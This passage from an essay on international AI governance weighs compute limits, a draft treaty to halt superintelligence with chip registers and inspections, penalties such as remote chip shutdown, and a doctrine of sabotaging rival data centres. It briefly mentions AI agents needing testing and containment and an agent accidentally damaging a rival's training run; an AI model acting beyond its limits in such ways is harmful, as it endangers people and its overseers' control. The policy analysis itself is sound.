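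Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A similar discovery would reduce the 29,000 chips to about 4,000 before negotiators could meet. Models can also gain abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

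Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run is visible before the model is finished. A compute limit is therefore a reasonable trigger for inspection, provided the parties can revise it quickly. It should not be written into a treaty that takes years to amend.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft shows what a complete and very strict regime might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could kill everyone. They do not think anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe, and they want to stop its development until someone does, possibly for decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping.

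The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth the size of the run in the example above. The limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would have to report it first and use only approved methods, while smaller runs would not be supervised.

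Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and list them in a register. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old chips only under supervision. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor the facilities continuously. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

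Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. This protection would weaken if training methods kept improving. If they became three times more efficient each year, then after two years the same cluster could match today's 10²⁴ run in under three months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but see no alternative. They hope interviews and whistleblowers can reveal violations, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This restriction would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because people can come up with new methods without a data centre.

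#### Two states in charge

The draft would bind every country that joined, but it gives control to the United States and China. At first, they would be the only members of an Executive Council that would set policy and approve surprise inspections. Each would have a veto, which no member of the IAEA's board has. The council could invite other states to join its discussions. The director-general of a technical body could tighten the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

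The United States and China could each block training runs in other states. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a medium-sized model with 10²³ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. Brazil would have no equivalent power over a run in California.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic, and say that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is a good reason to bind every country, including Brazil, but it does not explain why Brazil should have no vote. A council with a few more members could still act quickly, and governments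 that helped run the system would have less reason to resist its inspectors.

#### What the draft would cost and what it would miss

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They point to precedents for most of its parts, such as the hundreds of inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. One of the plan's authors warns in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* against reading too much into such comparisons, which show that states have done similar things "to some extent".

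A more serious problem is that the draft mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues assumed that governments would act before anyone had built a dangerous model. They acknowledge that once a model is dangerous just to run, inspectors would also have to control its use, which would be more intrusive. OpenAI's July agents, for example, were running on an existing model, so a treaty that stopped all new training the next day would still have needed rules for testing and containing that model.

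Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in limits this strict, and Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and building up in stages. People outside government continue to propose other designs. Just Security published Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* on 18 November 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Loss of chips, markets and money

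Finding a violation helps only if someone can respond before the developer finishes and copies the model. In the example above, that leaves at most 100 days. Penalties differ greatly in how fast they work and which states they can hurt.

Refusing to sell chips to a violator is too slow to stop a training run, because the violator can keep using the chips it already has. Refusing sales would also hurt smaller importers far more than the United States or China. Cutting off rented computing power is much faster, but it works only against developers who rent from abroad.

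The fastest peaceful penalty would be to switch off the chips. Scher and colleagues' draft allows for controls that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how they were being used. A country that accepted these controls would be letting two foreign governments shut down part of its economy. Few governments would gladly accept that after the June order took Anthropic's models offline around the world. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. This would protect small states from abuse by one country, but under the draft's voting rules it would also protect the United States and China from the penalty, because each could veto its use against itself.

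Daley favours penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to suspending access to each other's markets. A government loses little by taking the first step, so it can do so even when the evidence is uncertain. This is useful because most evidence of a violation will be uncertain, and a government whose only penalty is a trade war may prefer to ignore it.

Broader economic sanctions can hurt a state that depends on trade, but they take years to work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the discovery of Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 led to sanctions and then to a deal in 2015, which the United States later left. Sanctions helped bring Iran to an agreement, but a process that takes 13 years can't stop a training run. The American withdrawal also showed other governments that a state can make concessions and still lose the relief it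 was promised. For AI, sanctions would be more useful for persuading a country to join or rejoin a treaty than for stopping a project already under way.

None of these penalties would reliably restrain a great power. In 2023 Russia stopped allowing inspections under the START treaties. The commission that oversaw them consisted of American and Russian officials and decided by consensus, so the United States could not outvote Russia. An agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness. Each would comply mainly because it knew that if it quit, the other would too. That threat works only if the other side discovers cheating before it has fallen too far behind to respond, so early detection matters more between these two states than penalties.

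### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a harsher way to restrain a great power. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI before he moved to Meta. They expect voluntary halts to fail because armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think states will respect limits only if those limits are backed by force.

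Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country close to building superintelligence loses control of the system, other countries are in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project either way. If every government understands this, none will try to build superintelligence alone, because it expects the others to wreck the attempt. This deterrence requires no treaty, and they believe it already exists.

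Their argument depends on data centres being easy to attack. A government could put one underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies and hackers could still get in. Rivals would start with espionage, then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or power stations. The next step after that would be wider conflict.

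Sabotage would be faster than sanctions, and it could hurt the United States and China as well as weaker states. But only a few governments could carry out a serious attack on a frontier laboratory, so Kenya, for example, could not deter anyone this way. Relying on sabotage would let the states with the best hackers alone decide which projects are too dangerous.

#### Whether sabotage would lead to war

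The main objection is that attacks could escalate. A country whose data centre was attacked might retaliate against the attacker's data centres, or against something more valuable. Businesses and public services also rely on many of these data centres, and an attack on a power station could cut off a city's electricity. Nuclear-armed states would be taking these risks with each other, often in secret and with little time to think.

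Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments can manage the danger, as they did with nuclear weapons. They propose that rivals make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, improve their cyberattacks so that nobody needs to use missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. Rivals would also agree not to fortify those sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that neither could feel safe enough to strike first. Inspections would help each side avoid attacking data centres that only run ordinary services, and the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and colleagues want this standoff to be temporary.

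This answers the worry about civilians fairly well but leaves a large risk of misunderstanding. The United States and China have not even defined an AI incident, so they are a long way from agreeing on a scale of permitted attacks. If an American AI agent accidentally damaged a Chinese training run, Beijing would find it hard to believe that the damage was an accident, and harder still if covert sabotage were normal policy. A government that relied on sabotage would undermine the one warning line the two countries have promised each other.

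Covert sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because it is meant to look like an ordinary technical failure. A government that does not know its project was attacked will probably try again. An open attack is a clear warning, but it is more likely to bring retaliation. No one knows which project would be worth attacking, either, so governments would be deciding whether to attack under the same uncertainty that ended cooperation in the Magdeburg experiment.

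Finally, the risk of sabotage makes inspection harder to accept, because a register of every large group of chips is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a government that knows others could disable its chips is less likely to break the treaty. But a government deciding whether to sign would worry about attacks on its own data centres. It would probably let inspectors in only if doing so made an attack less likely, and its rivals would have to promise this convincingly before they received the register.
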